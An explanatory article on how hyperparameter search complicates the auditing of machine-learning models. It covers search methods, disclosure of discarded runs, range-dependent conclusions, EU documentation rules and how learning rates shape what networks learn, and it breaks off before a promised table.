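# Auditing models whose behaviour was shaped by hyperparameter search

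## What hyperparameter search is and why it complicates an audit

Hyperparameter search means training a machine learning model several times under different settings and keeping the version that scores best. These settings, called hyperparameters, are chosen by a developer or a search program rather than learned from data. They include the size of each training step, the length of training, and the number of examples each step averages over. An audit of such a model examines how it behaves and whether its developer's account of it is true. The auditor is usually someone who did not build the model.

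### Training a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

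$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \lambda w)$$

Here $w$ is one weight, $g$ its gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Suppose the weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 2.0. With no weight decay, a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weight to 0.48. A learning rate of 0.5 changes it to −0.50, which may be far past the point where the loss stopped falling, and training with steps this large may never converge.

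The learning rate scales every step. The batch size is the number of examples the program uses to estimate the gradient for each step, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size; in the example, a decay of 0.1 would take off a further 0.0005. Initialisation is the rule for drawing the random starting weights. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and a run is one training of one model under one configuration and one seed.

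Developers use training data for the gradient steps and separate validation data to compare runs. If they also hold out a test set, they leave it unused until they have chosen a run.

### Two nested problems

Researchers write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the run itself, which takes training data, a configuration $h$ and a seed $s$ and returns weights:

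$$w(h,s) = \mathrm{Train}(D_{\text{train}}, h, s)$$

The outer problem goes through the set $T$ of runs that the developer tried and keeps the one with the best selection score, usually loss or accuracy on the validation data. If $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss, the winner is

$$(h^*, s^*) = \arg\min_{(h,s)\in T} L_{\text{val}}\big(w(h,s)\big)$$

The usual textbook version leaves out the seed. In *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), a widely used statement of it, the inner problem returns the weights that minimise the training loss. The paper's example is ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and the outer problem only picks the strength of the penalty. The inner problem then has exactly one solution, which anyone who knows the data and the penalty can recompute. Deep networks lack this guarantee. *Mathematical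 Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the limits of the nested form that developers rarely solve the inner problem exactly, and that repeated use of the validation data can cause overfitting to that data. The weights a run produces depend on where it started and when it stopped, so the formula should include the seed.

Even a modest hyperparameter search produces many models. A search over four learning rates, three weight decays and three batch sizes covers 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Training each with two seeds gives 72 runs, of which the developer ships one and discards 71. The discarded runs include one with the same configuration as the shipped model, so the developer has selected a seed as well as a configuration. Adding another hyperparameter with three values would bring the total to 216 runs.

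### Ways of searching

The search just described is a grid search, in which the developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains every combination. Random search draws configurations at random from stated ranges until the budget runs out. It tends to do better when only a few of the hyperparameters matter much. With nine runs and two hyperparameters, a grid tries three values of each and random search tries nine, so random search covers the learning rate more finely if that is the only one that matters. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to fit a statistical model that predicts the score of untried configurations. It trains the configuration that looks most promising or most informative, updates the model and repeats. In manual search, a person looks at the results so far and decides what to try next.

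These methods differ in how much of the search a second person could repeat. Repeating a grid search requires only its list of values, while repeating a random search requires its ranges, random number generator and seed. Bayesian optimisation also requires the statistical model and the rule for picking the next trial. Manual search is harder to repeat. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* that the values a person tried may survive, but the reasons for choosing them usually do not.

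A language model can also run the search. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's set-up to compare search methods. Each method had 24 hours on one processor to tune 14 hyperparameters of a language model with about 50 million weights, and was run three times with different seeds. The score was validation loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and the starting configuration scored about 0.991. Random search reached 0.9873 on average, and TPE, a Bayesian method, 0.9768. An agent restricted to the same 14 hyperparameters hardly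 improved on the start, at 0.9904. An agent free to rewrite the training code reached 0.9770 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. Ferreira and colleagues rank that below TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is a tenth or less of the variation between seeds, and newer models may well have changed the order. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which the same language model adjusted the proposals of a classical program.

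For an auditor, an agent's freedom to edit code matters more than the ranking. Fourteen numbers fully describe a run in the fixed contest, but not one whose training program an agent rewrote three hundred times.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, calls traditional hyperparameter search infeasible at the largest scale because each run costs too much. Developers instead tune a small proxy model, derive the large model's settings from it, and then train the large model once or a few times. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a developer who does this as "being optimistic", and how far the optimism is justified depends on the rule for converting the settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, so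 the proxy model needs more tuning runs than the large model would.

Spending gives some idea of how much experimentation precedes a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research institute Epoch AI that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest is only an upper limit on spending for tuning, because it also covers synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Whatever share went to tuning, when developers use a proxy model to choose the settings, the score they rely on belongs to a different network from the one the public uses.

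### Why people tune by hand

People still tune hyperparameters by hand, even though search programs are easy to get. Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and then surveyed 71, of whom 31 finished the questionnaire. Manual tuning was the most common method among the respondents, ahead of Bayesian optimisation, grid search and random search. Over 97% wanted their search to improve performance. But 69% also wanted to understand their model, and for that they relied mainly on manual tuning, which let them guess the effect of a value, change the value and see what happened.

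Some of the other motives were more mundane. Two academics used grid search because their research communities knew it and would have wanted an explanation of Bayesian optimisation. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Another interviewee preferred manual tuning because the requirement, that the model's output behave smoothly, was hard to express as a formula. This matters to an auditor because the interviewee was selecting for a property that no recorded score measures. One interviewee would use random search when only the best model counts and "no one asks how I got there", but an auditor needs to know how. The study recruited respondents through email and social media, so the percentages describe the sample rather than the profession, but the motives are plausible.

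A model's accuracy can depend on who tunes it. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people the same image classifier, data, processor and seed, and two hours to choose values for 15 hyperparameters. Accuracy on this task varied widely with those values, averaging 41.8%, give or take 24.3 points, over 320 random configurations. The participants tried 463 configurations in total, about 15 each. Anand and colleagues then retrained each person's final choice under ten seeds and measured it on test images, so that a single lucky run could not decide the result. The rank correlation between months of deep learning experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. Experienced participants mostly started from the default values and needed fewer tries, while novices reported guessing a lot. Even among the experts,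 accuracy differed by as much as five points.

It is a small study of one network on one task. The researchers recruited experienced participants through their own deep learning course and novices through posters and email lists, so the groups probably differed in more than experience. The claim that novices, intermediates and experts all differ significantly rests on a test of the spread of accuracy within each group, not its average. Despite these doubts, the study shows that different people produced different models with everything else held equal. The finished model contains no record of the fifteen or so attempts behind it.

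### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, a public quarrel began over whether this sort of trial and error is a respectable way to do science. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won the test-of-time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference. In his talk there, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), a craft whose practitioners get results without knowing why.

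Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous, because the field had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though they worked, in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees.

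LeCun's history is a good argument about how to invent things, but it leaves an auditor with roughly the same problem Rahimi described. LeCun agreed that understanding lagged behind practice and that people should work on closing the gap. An auditor has to judge a finished model and cannot wait for that work, even if it is natural for theory to arrive late.

### What an auditor must be able to do

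*Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), a *Science* report on what followed this dispute, distinguishes the alchemy problem from two others that people often confuse with it: researchers cannot reproduce one another's results, and nobody can explain how a particular model reaches its conclusions. The distinction is useful because an auditor can succeed at one of these problems and fail at the others.

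A model is auditable to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour from its training set-up, inspect how it produces that behaviour, and verify claims about both. Predicting means saying in advance, from the data, configuration and seed, what the trained network will do, including in situations that nobody has yet measured. Inspecting means finding the mechanism, the internal computation that produces a given behaviour. Verifying means checking the developer's account against evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. Someone who repeats a run exactly and obtains the same weights has verified how they came about, but may have no idea what they compute. It is also possible to trace a mechanism in detail and still be unable to tell whether the model came from the training its developer described.

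Hyperparameter search makes auditing harder because the selection score constrains only what it measures. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) states an assumption that is left implicit in most searches, that the data used for the model's final evaluation resemble the validation data. Suppose that two of the 72 runs both classify 91% of the validation photographs correctly, one by the shape of the animal and the other by the grass behind it. If every cow in the validation set stands on grass, the score gives no good reason to prefer either run, and the search may select the second because of a difference in the third decimal place. Researchers call it underspecification when many models reach the same score but behave differently on other data. A better search program does not help, since it only finds high scores faster.

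Outsiders usually see only the winning configuration. Google Research's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), a guide by engineers who tune models, says that the recipes people use are "rarely documented" and that papers "gloss over the process" to tell a cleaner story. The engineers add that they don't know the best recipe either and can't hope to find it until others write theirs down. Anand and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to publish their final hyperparameters, which would let a reader repeat the winning run if the seed were published too. But this would reveal nothing about the other 71 or why the developer preferred this one. For that, an auditor needs a search record, which is a log of every configuration tried, its result and the reason for each choice.

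## Finding out which runs were tried and how the winner was chosen

Auditors seldom receive a complete search record and usually have to piece one together from configuration files, training logs, old messages and the memories of the people involved, so it helps to know what to ask for and why.

### What to request

The table lists the main requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves partway through a run.

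| Request | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The range of values for each hyperparameter, and the reason for that range | Whether another reasonable range would have changed the conclusion |
| The number of runs, with every result | How much the winner owes to the number of attempts |
| Failed, stopped and restarted runs | Whether runs disappeared because they crashed or because someone disliked the result |
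| The selection score and any informal criteria | What the search favoured and what it ignored |
| Changes during a run | Whether one configuration describes the whole of training |
| The rule for choosing or averaging checkpoints | Which moment of which run became the released model |
| The person or program behind each decision, and what they could see at the time | Whether test results influenced the choice |

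A developer's configuration file may not match the settings the training program used, because options typed on the command line can override the file. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training the open Olmo language models, therefore lists the configuration after all overrides as a field to record, along with the code version with any local changes, the seeds, the policy on failures and retries, and the raw logs. These fields are for replicating a single run, so an auditor should add the runs the developer abandoned and the reasons for abandoning them.

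Logs are useful even when the configuration is right. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers continued training a small Olmo model from a published checkpoint, using the published settings. The program calculated the learning-rate schedule from a target of 50 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The rate reached zero slightly early, so the last 11 of 23,852 updates changed nothing. This did no harm, but the researchers needed the log of individual updates to confirm that.

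Sometimes the final model does not come from a single winning run. For the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers ran the middle stage of training twice, with different seeds for the order of the data, and averaged the resulting weights. They also cut the planned learning-rate schedule short at 5.5 trillion tokens. An auditor who asked only for "the configuration of the winning run" could miss both facts.

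### How the choice of range can decide the conclusion

Developers often defend a setting by reporting that it beat the alternatives. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result of such a comparison can reverse depending on the ranges searched.

Their main example compares three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plain rule given earlier. Heavy Ball adds momentum, so that each step carries over part of the previous ones. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and divides it by an estimate of their typical size:

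$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $v$ is a running average of the squared gradients, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero, usually $10^{-8}$.

Cooper and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first repeated a well-known 2017 comparison, which tried learning rates in powers of two and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD and Heavy Ball reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also varied $\epsilon$, up to $10^{12}$, the three optimisers performed about equally. This is because $\sqrt{v}$ hardly matters when $\epsilon$ is $10^{11}$, so Adam's step becomes $(\eta/\epsilon)\,m$, which is in effect a Heavy Ball step. A learning rate of $6 \times 10^{10}$ then acts like 0.6, an ordinary value for Heavy Ball on this task.

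Each configuration was trained five times, but the error bars did not show what a different range of settings would have produced. Repeating a run with new seeds measures only how much results vary by chance within one range.

The example is a little staged, because Cooper and colleagues knew that Adam could imitate Heavy Ball and admit they were certain of the outcome beforehand. It proves that the range can reverse a conclusion, but not that this happens often. Their second example looks more like an ordinary accident. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, using Heavy Ball and a variant of it called Nesterov, ten times for each combination of optimiser and grid. Nesterov did better with learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better with only 10, 20, 30 and 40. The second grid omits five of the nine values in the first, and a developer could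 easily have picked either.

To make the worry precise, Cooper and colleagues borrow a demon from Descartes. The demon runs whatever searches it likes, with any ranges and seeds, erases the logs it does not want and presents the rest to an observer. Every log that the observer sees is genuine. Write $\Diamond_t\,\varphi$ if the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring about $\varphi$ in an expected time of at most $t$, and $Bp$ if the observer concludes $p$. A way of drawing conclusions is then safe from deception within time $t$ if, for every claim $p$,

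$$\neg(\Diamond_t Bp \land \Diamond_t B\neg p)$$

The demon may be able to lead the observer to one of the two conclusions, but it must not be able to choose which one. An observer who simply trusts the best score in the logs fails this condition in both examples.

A more sceptical observer, $B_*$, can pass it by accepting $p$ only if the naive observer $B_n$ would accept $p$ and the demon could not have led $B_n$ to the opposite:

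$$B_*p \equiv B_np \land \neg\Diamond_t B_n\neg p$$

Suppose the demon could bring $B_*$ to accept $p$ and could also bring it to accept $\neg p$. The first requires that the demon cannot lead $B_n$ to $\neg p$, and the second requires that it can, which is a contradiction. The proof is neat, but usually nobody can work out everything a demon might achieve.

Cooper and colleagues therefore offer a version for random search that a developer could carry out. The developer makes $K \times R$ random trials, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it on its own. The guarantee holds if

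$$R \ge \sqrt{t\,e^{\gamma K}/K}$$

where $\gamma$ limits how far the permitted search distributions may differ. No set of configurations may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. (One step of the published proof relies on $1/(1+x) \le e^{-x}$, which is false for positive $x$, but $1/(1+x) \le 2^{-x}$ holds for $x$ between 0 and 1 and gives the same bound.)

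The number of runs the defence needs depends heavily on the assumed value of $\gamma$. Against a demon with time for 1,000 runs, and with groups of ten, the defence needs 17 groups (170 runs) if $\gamma$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 1, it needs 1,485 groups (14,850 runs), far more than the demon itself has time for. If one developer fixes $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$ while another varies it, no finite $\gamma$ covers both, because the second search includes values that the first can never draw. By assuming a finite $\gamma$, the guarantee excludes the change of range that caused the trouble in the main example, so it is useful only after people have agreed which ranges are reasonable.

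Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule in their own test. They made 200 runs with each optimiser, randomly drew 11 comparisons between single runs, took the majority verdict and repeated this 10,000 times. The verdict went against "SGD beats Adam" in 78.8% of the repeats. An observer who requires 75% agreement would reject the claim, and one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The figure for Heavy Ball against Adam was 83.2%.

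The logs also show why an auditor needs the failed runs. Dozens of the 200 Heavy Ball runs ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. The best Heavy Ball run reached 92.44% and the best Adam run 92.14%. Someone who saw only the best runs might slightly prefer Heavy Ball and would miss that it often fails within these ranges.

Cooper and colleagues were comparing training methods, not auditing a model, but the same problem arises whenever a developer claims that a setting "made no difference" to some behaviour. They advise widening each range until performance gets worse at the edges. An auditor can quickly check whether the ranges were wide enough, since a winning value at the edge of its range suggests that the search stopped too soon.

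### How good a score to expect from a given number of runs

The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, so a reported best score means little without the number of runs behind it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score after $n$ runs, for every $n$ up to the number actually made. They estimate it from the scores that the search has already produced:

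$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat P(V\le v)^n - \hat P(V<v)^n\big)$$

$\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of runs that scored $v$ or lower. The best of $n$ runs scores $v$ or lower only if all $n$ do. If the runs are independent, the probability of that is the share raised to the power $n$. The subtraction leaves the probability that the best score is exactly $v$.

Suppose that five runs score 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90. For the best of three runs, the calculation is:

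| Score | Share at or below | Share cubed | Chance that this is the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.152 |
| 85 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.296 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Multiplying each score by its chance of being the best of three and adding the results gives 85.6. The same formula gives 77.0 for one run and 83.0 for the best of two. The estimate is somewhat low when there are few runs, because the formula can count the same run more than once. The best of three different runs from these five would average 87.5.

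Now suppose the developer deletes the two weakest runs as failures. The expected score of a single run rises from 77.0 to 85.0, and a recipe that does badly in two of five runs looks dependable.

Dodge and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers that sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression, the simpler classifier, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, but the other, a neural network, overtook it with larger budgets. They also used the method to estimate how many trials a published score would have required. One paper's score would have required about 18 days of processor time, which the paper had not reported. An auditor who can rerun a search could use the same approach to test a developer's claim to have tried only a few configurations.

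The formula assumes that the trials are independent, as they are in random search. In Bayesian, manual or agent-run search, each trial depends on the earlier results, so the curve can no longer be read as an expectation. Selection also tends to inflate the winner's validation score, and the formula does not correct for this.

### What public records disclose

Disclosure is rare even for small studies. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything the team recommends reporting. A few large projects have published much more.

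An early case was OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta released in 2022. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all its development notes, including the full daily logbook. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, the logbook is 114 pages long and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Lockwood calculates from the arithmetic required that the processors did useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. Meta's engineers also changed the learning rate several times during the run. A logbook like this is good evidence about interruptions and repairs, but weaker evidence about configurations that nobody ran.

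The Olmo project publishes weights, data, code and training logs, which is enough for outsiders to resume training from an intermediate checkpoint. Its tables of settings describe the stages that led to the released model, so they help outsiders repeat that training but contain little about the runs the project rejected.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops AI models, trained a language model called SmolLM3. It complains that research reports "only show what worked". The team had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that the program split the model across several processors and mistakenly gave them all the same seed instead of a different one each. The team noticed because the model performed worse than expected; in a run record, an entry reading "seed: 42" would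 have looked normal.

*What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook, reports that experiments and debugging used over 160,000 processor-hours, more than half as many as the final run. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* links to the training configurations and promises the logs and intermediate checkpoints. The playbook is candid about failures, but its writers chose which runs to describe, so an auditor would still want the full list.

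The fullest of these records comes from Marin, an open laboratory that gives each experiment a public discussion page with links to the code and measurements. Its 32-billion-parameter model had a troubled history, and an outsider can follow the decision to change the architecture at step 80,000 from beginning to end.

The loss had been jumping upwards occasionally. At about step 56,400 the team lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200 it added a filter against unusually large updates, which someone then accidentally switched off for several thousand steps. By step 80,000 the jumps had become unmanageable, so the team went back to the saved checkpoint and tried two repairs. Rebuilding the optimiser's internal state (experiment 1390) helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to another optimiser, Muon (experiment 1380), also failed after a while. The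 team then added QK-Norm (experiment 1395), which rescales the quantities that a language model compares to select which earlier words to use. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and stopped jumping.

Marin also explains why it had not used QK-Norm from the start. A smaller model and a trial of a larger one had both been stable without it, and the team admits to "some hubris". So the record contains the decision, the alternatives, the evidence and the reason for the delay. The record doesn't prove that QK-Norm was necessary. Marin acknowledges that it never tuned Muon properly and that the accident with the filter may have made things worse.

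The Marin team also abandoned one version of the final stage of training. After training on 1.07 trillion tokens, it discovered that the data contained test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that its shuffling method was poor. It repeated the stage with different mathematics data and a better shuffle, and the average over 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2. Because the team changed both at once, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

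Records this open also let an auditor find unexplained choices. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes from a test of learning-rate schedules that the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve, is best. Yet the 32-billion-weight run held its rate constant for a while and then lowered it, a design that the same entry describes as not terrible. There may well be a good reason, since a constant rate lets a team postpone deciding when to stop, but an auditor would ask what it was. The discussion pages and logs are a better place to look for the answer than the later summaries. Marin warns that its account of an earlier model, written after the run, may contain minor inaccuracies.

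### What EU law requires

Most developers publish nothing like this, so an auditor may have to rely on records the law requires them to keep. *Annex XI* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. Point 2 requires relevant information about the development process. The developer must describe its main design decisions and give the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also state what it built the model to "optimise for" and explain how the various "parameters" matter.

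This wording does not mention discarded runs. A regulator could argue that a developer can't properly give the rationale for a choice without describing the alternatives. But the developer could reply with a paragraph on why its final learning rate is sensible, and that would arguably satisfy the text. "Optimise for" is also ambiguous, since a developer might name the training loss and leave out the score it used to pick the winner. "Parameters" is just as unclear, because point 1 of the annex uses it for the model's weights, but a developer can hardly explain the relevance of billions of individual weights, so here it may include hyperparameters.

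The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form on which signatories can record such information. A completed form is a good place to start, but it does not replace the requests in the table above. Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but a private auditor needs the developer's agreement.

### Documents, queries and confidentiality

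In some audits, auditors use no documents and only query the model. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. They distinguish it from white-box access, which includes the weights and internal computations, and from "outside-the-box" access to the developer's methods, code, data, documentation and internal test results. They argue that documents let auditors scrutinise the development process and design better-targeted tests. This seems right for hyperparameter search. If auditors learn that a developer rejected three runs for giving rude answers, they know to test the fourth for rudeness in unusual settings. Without that knowledge, they might never test those settings.

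Documents can guide an auditor's tests of a model, but they are a poor substitute for those tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. A search record is only an account of how someone made that system, and it may be incomplete or false.

Developers have reasons to keep records private. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, says they have become more reluctant to disclose their training data as competition has grown. A search record may be just as sensitive, because it would give a rival the results of failed experiments for free, and the SmolLM3 figures suggest how much those can cost. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also points out that giving auditors more access brings them closer to being able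 to rebuild the system from scratch.

This is a fair argument against publishing the record, but a weaker one against letting an auditor read it in confidence, perhaps on the developer's own computers. Casper and colleagues discuss safeguards for this kind of access. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers cannot otherwise interpret the results. For a tuned model, the auditor would state which items in the table the developer supplied and which it refused.

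## How training settings change what a network learns

To use a search record, an auditor needs to know how the settings it lists affect a network. Some effects follow from the arithmetic of the training update. Others are patterns researchers have observed in particular networks, often much smaller than the ones people use.

### The learning rate limits the curvature

Take a network with a single weight $x$ and the loss $ax^2/2$. The number $a$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as $x$ moves. The gradient is $ax$, so one step of gradient descent gives

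$$x \leftarrow x - \eta a x = (1-\eta a)\,x$$

Every step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that

$$0 < a < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

Gradient descent on a quadratic converges only if the curvature is below a limit, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Suppose the curvature is 25, the minimum is at $x = 0$ and $x$ starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.5, so $x$ goes to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.4, further from the minimum each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.75, so $x$ shrinks steadily.

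The loss of a real network has a curvature in every direction the weights can move. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness, which is formally the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Close to a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't settle in a minimum with sharpness 150, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 can. The learning rate therefore restricts where a run can end, even among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

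Experiments suggest that the sharpness mostly adjusts to the learning rate during training. People had long assumed that developers found a learning rate to suit the sharpness. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, describe the reasoning behind that assumption, which was that deep learning works even though nobody knows the sharpness in advance, so trial and error must be finding a learning rate below the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but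 kept falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability.

### Why training survives at the edge

On a purely quadratic loss, a network past the limit would diverge. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, summarise the usual explanation of why real networks do not, which is called self-stabilisation. A small example shows how it works. Let the loss be $cx^2/2$, where the curvature $c$ is now a weight too. Gradient descent changes both:

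$$x \leftarrow (1-\eta c)\,x \qquad\qquad c \leftarrow c - \eta\,\frac{x^2}{2}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, $x = 0.1$ and $c = 21$, $c$ starts slightly above the limit of 20. At first $x$ changes sign at every step and its size grows by about 10%, while $c$ hardly moves. But the drop in $c$ grows with the square of $x$, so after about 35 steps the swings have reached 1.5 and $c$ has fallen below 20. The swings then die away, and $c$ settles just under 19. In a real network, other parts of the loss keep pushing the sharpness back up, so it hovers around the limit.

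The curvature ends noticeably below the limit in this example and in many simple models, but very close to it in real networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves like the real networks and proved why its curvature ends close to the limit. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues derived a differential equation, the central flow, for the slow movement that remains after averaging out the oscillations. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the limit of $2/\eta$ from the relation between consecutive steps. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate lets it rise. Initialisation, network width and warm-up (raising the learning rate gradually at the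 start) affect whether that happens.

Language models rarely train with full batches or plain gradient descent, so the limit of $2/\eta$ does not apply to them directly. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, used a different test. They approximated the loss around a checkpoint with a quadratic, corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated further training at several multiples of the real learning rate. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulation stays stable at the real rate but diverges at 1.2 times that rate.

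In one study of over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million weights, many checkpoints were at the edge of stability. At this edge, the learning rate is about as high as it can be without making training unstable. The exceptions came mainly after the learning rate had dropped far enough or when the batches were small. Too high a learning rate took training well past the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the highest stable rate was on average only a tenth of the rate actually used, and such runs ended with a higher loss.

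If a developer used full batches and a constant learning rate, an auditor might be able to estimate that rate by dividing 2 by the finished network's sharpness. This won't work for most language models, because developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training. The auditor would need the whole schedule from the logs.

### Which training examples benefit

Two networks could differ in sharpness and still behave alike, so Kwag and colleagues tested whether the edge affects what a network learns. They trained a small classifier to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 photographs, using full batches and a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness reached the limit of 200, they continued the run in two copies. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 in one copy and halved it in the other, which raised the second copy's limit to 400 and took it off the edge.

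Kwag and colleagues had marked four groups of 50 pictures: typical ones, borderline ones, typical ones with the wrong label, and artificially unusual ones. Since smaller steps cover less distance, they compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps. The copy that stayed at the edge learned the unusual and mislabelled pictures faster, while the copy with the lower rate learned the typical and borderline ones faster. Their figures show medians over five seeds.

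The researchers' explanation is that, at the edge, the net movement of the weights is mainly along the sharpest direction, so the pictures whose gradients point that way gain most. The unusual pictures had all been shifted in the same direction, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers shifted them the same distance in random directions instead. When the loss was cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, only the mislabelled pictures benefited, because a picture that the network already classifies confidently produces almost no gradient.

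This is good evidence that changing the learning rate alone can change which examples a network learns first, but it doesn't give an auditor a rule such as "higher rates make models more robust". In a preliminary test with one seed, the copy at the edge resisted deliberately misleading changes to borderline pictures better than the other copy, but the result reversed when the researchers made the unusual pictures more extreme. The trade-off also weakened as the number of classes grew.

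### When an easy feature is misleading

The grass behind the cow is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied how the learning rate affects a network's reliance on such features.

Most of the datasets pair an easy, misleading feature with a harder, reliable one. In one set of handwritten digits, the colour of the digit matches the label in 97.5% of the training images, but the shape always does. In another, each image contains two digits, and the label is the dimmer one. A third puts a digit beside a photograph of an object, and the label is the object. In the test images, the easy feature no longer predicts the label, so test accuracy shows how well the network has learned the harder one.

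They trained most of the networks at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly, and averaged the results over at least three seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over the rates tried. (For the faces, the accuracy is that of the worst-scoring group.)

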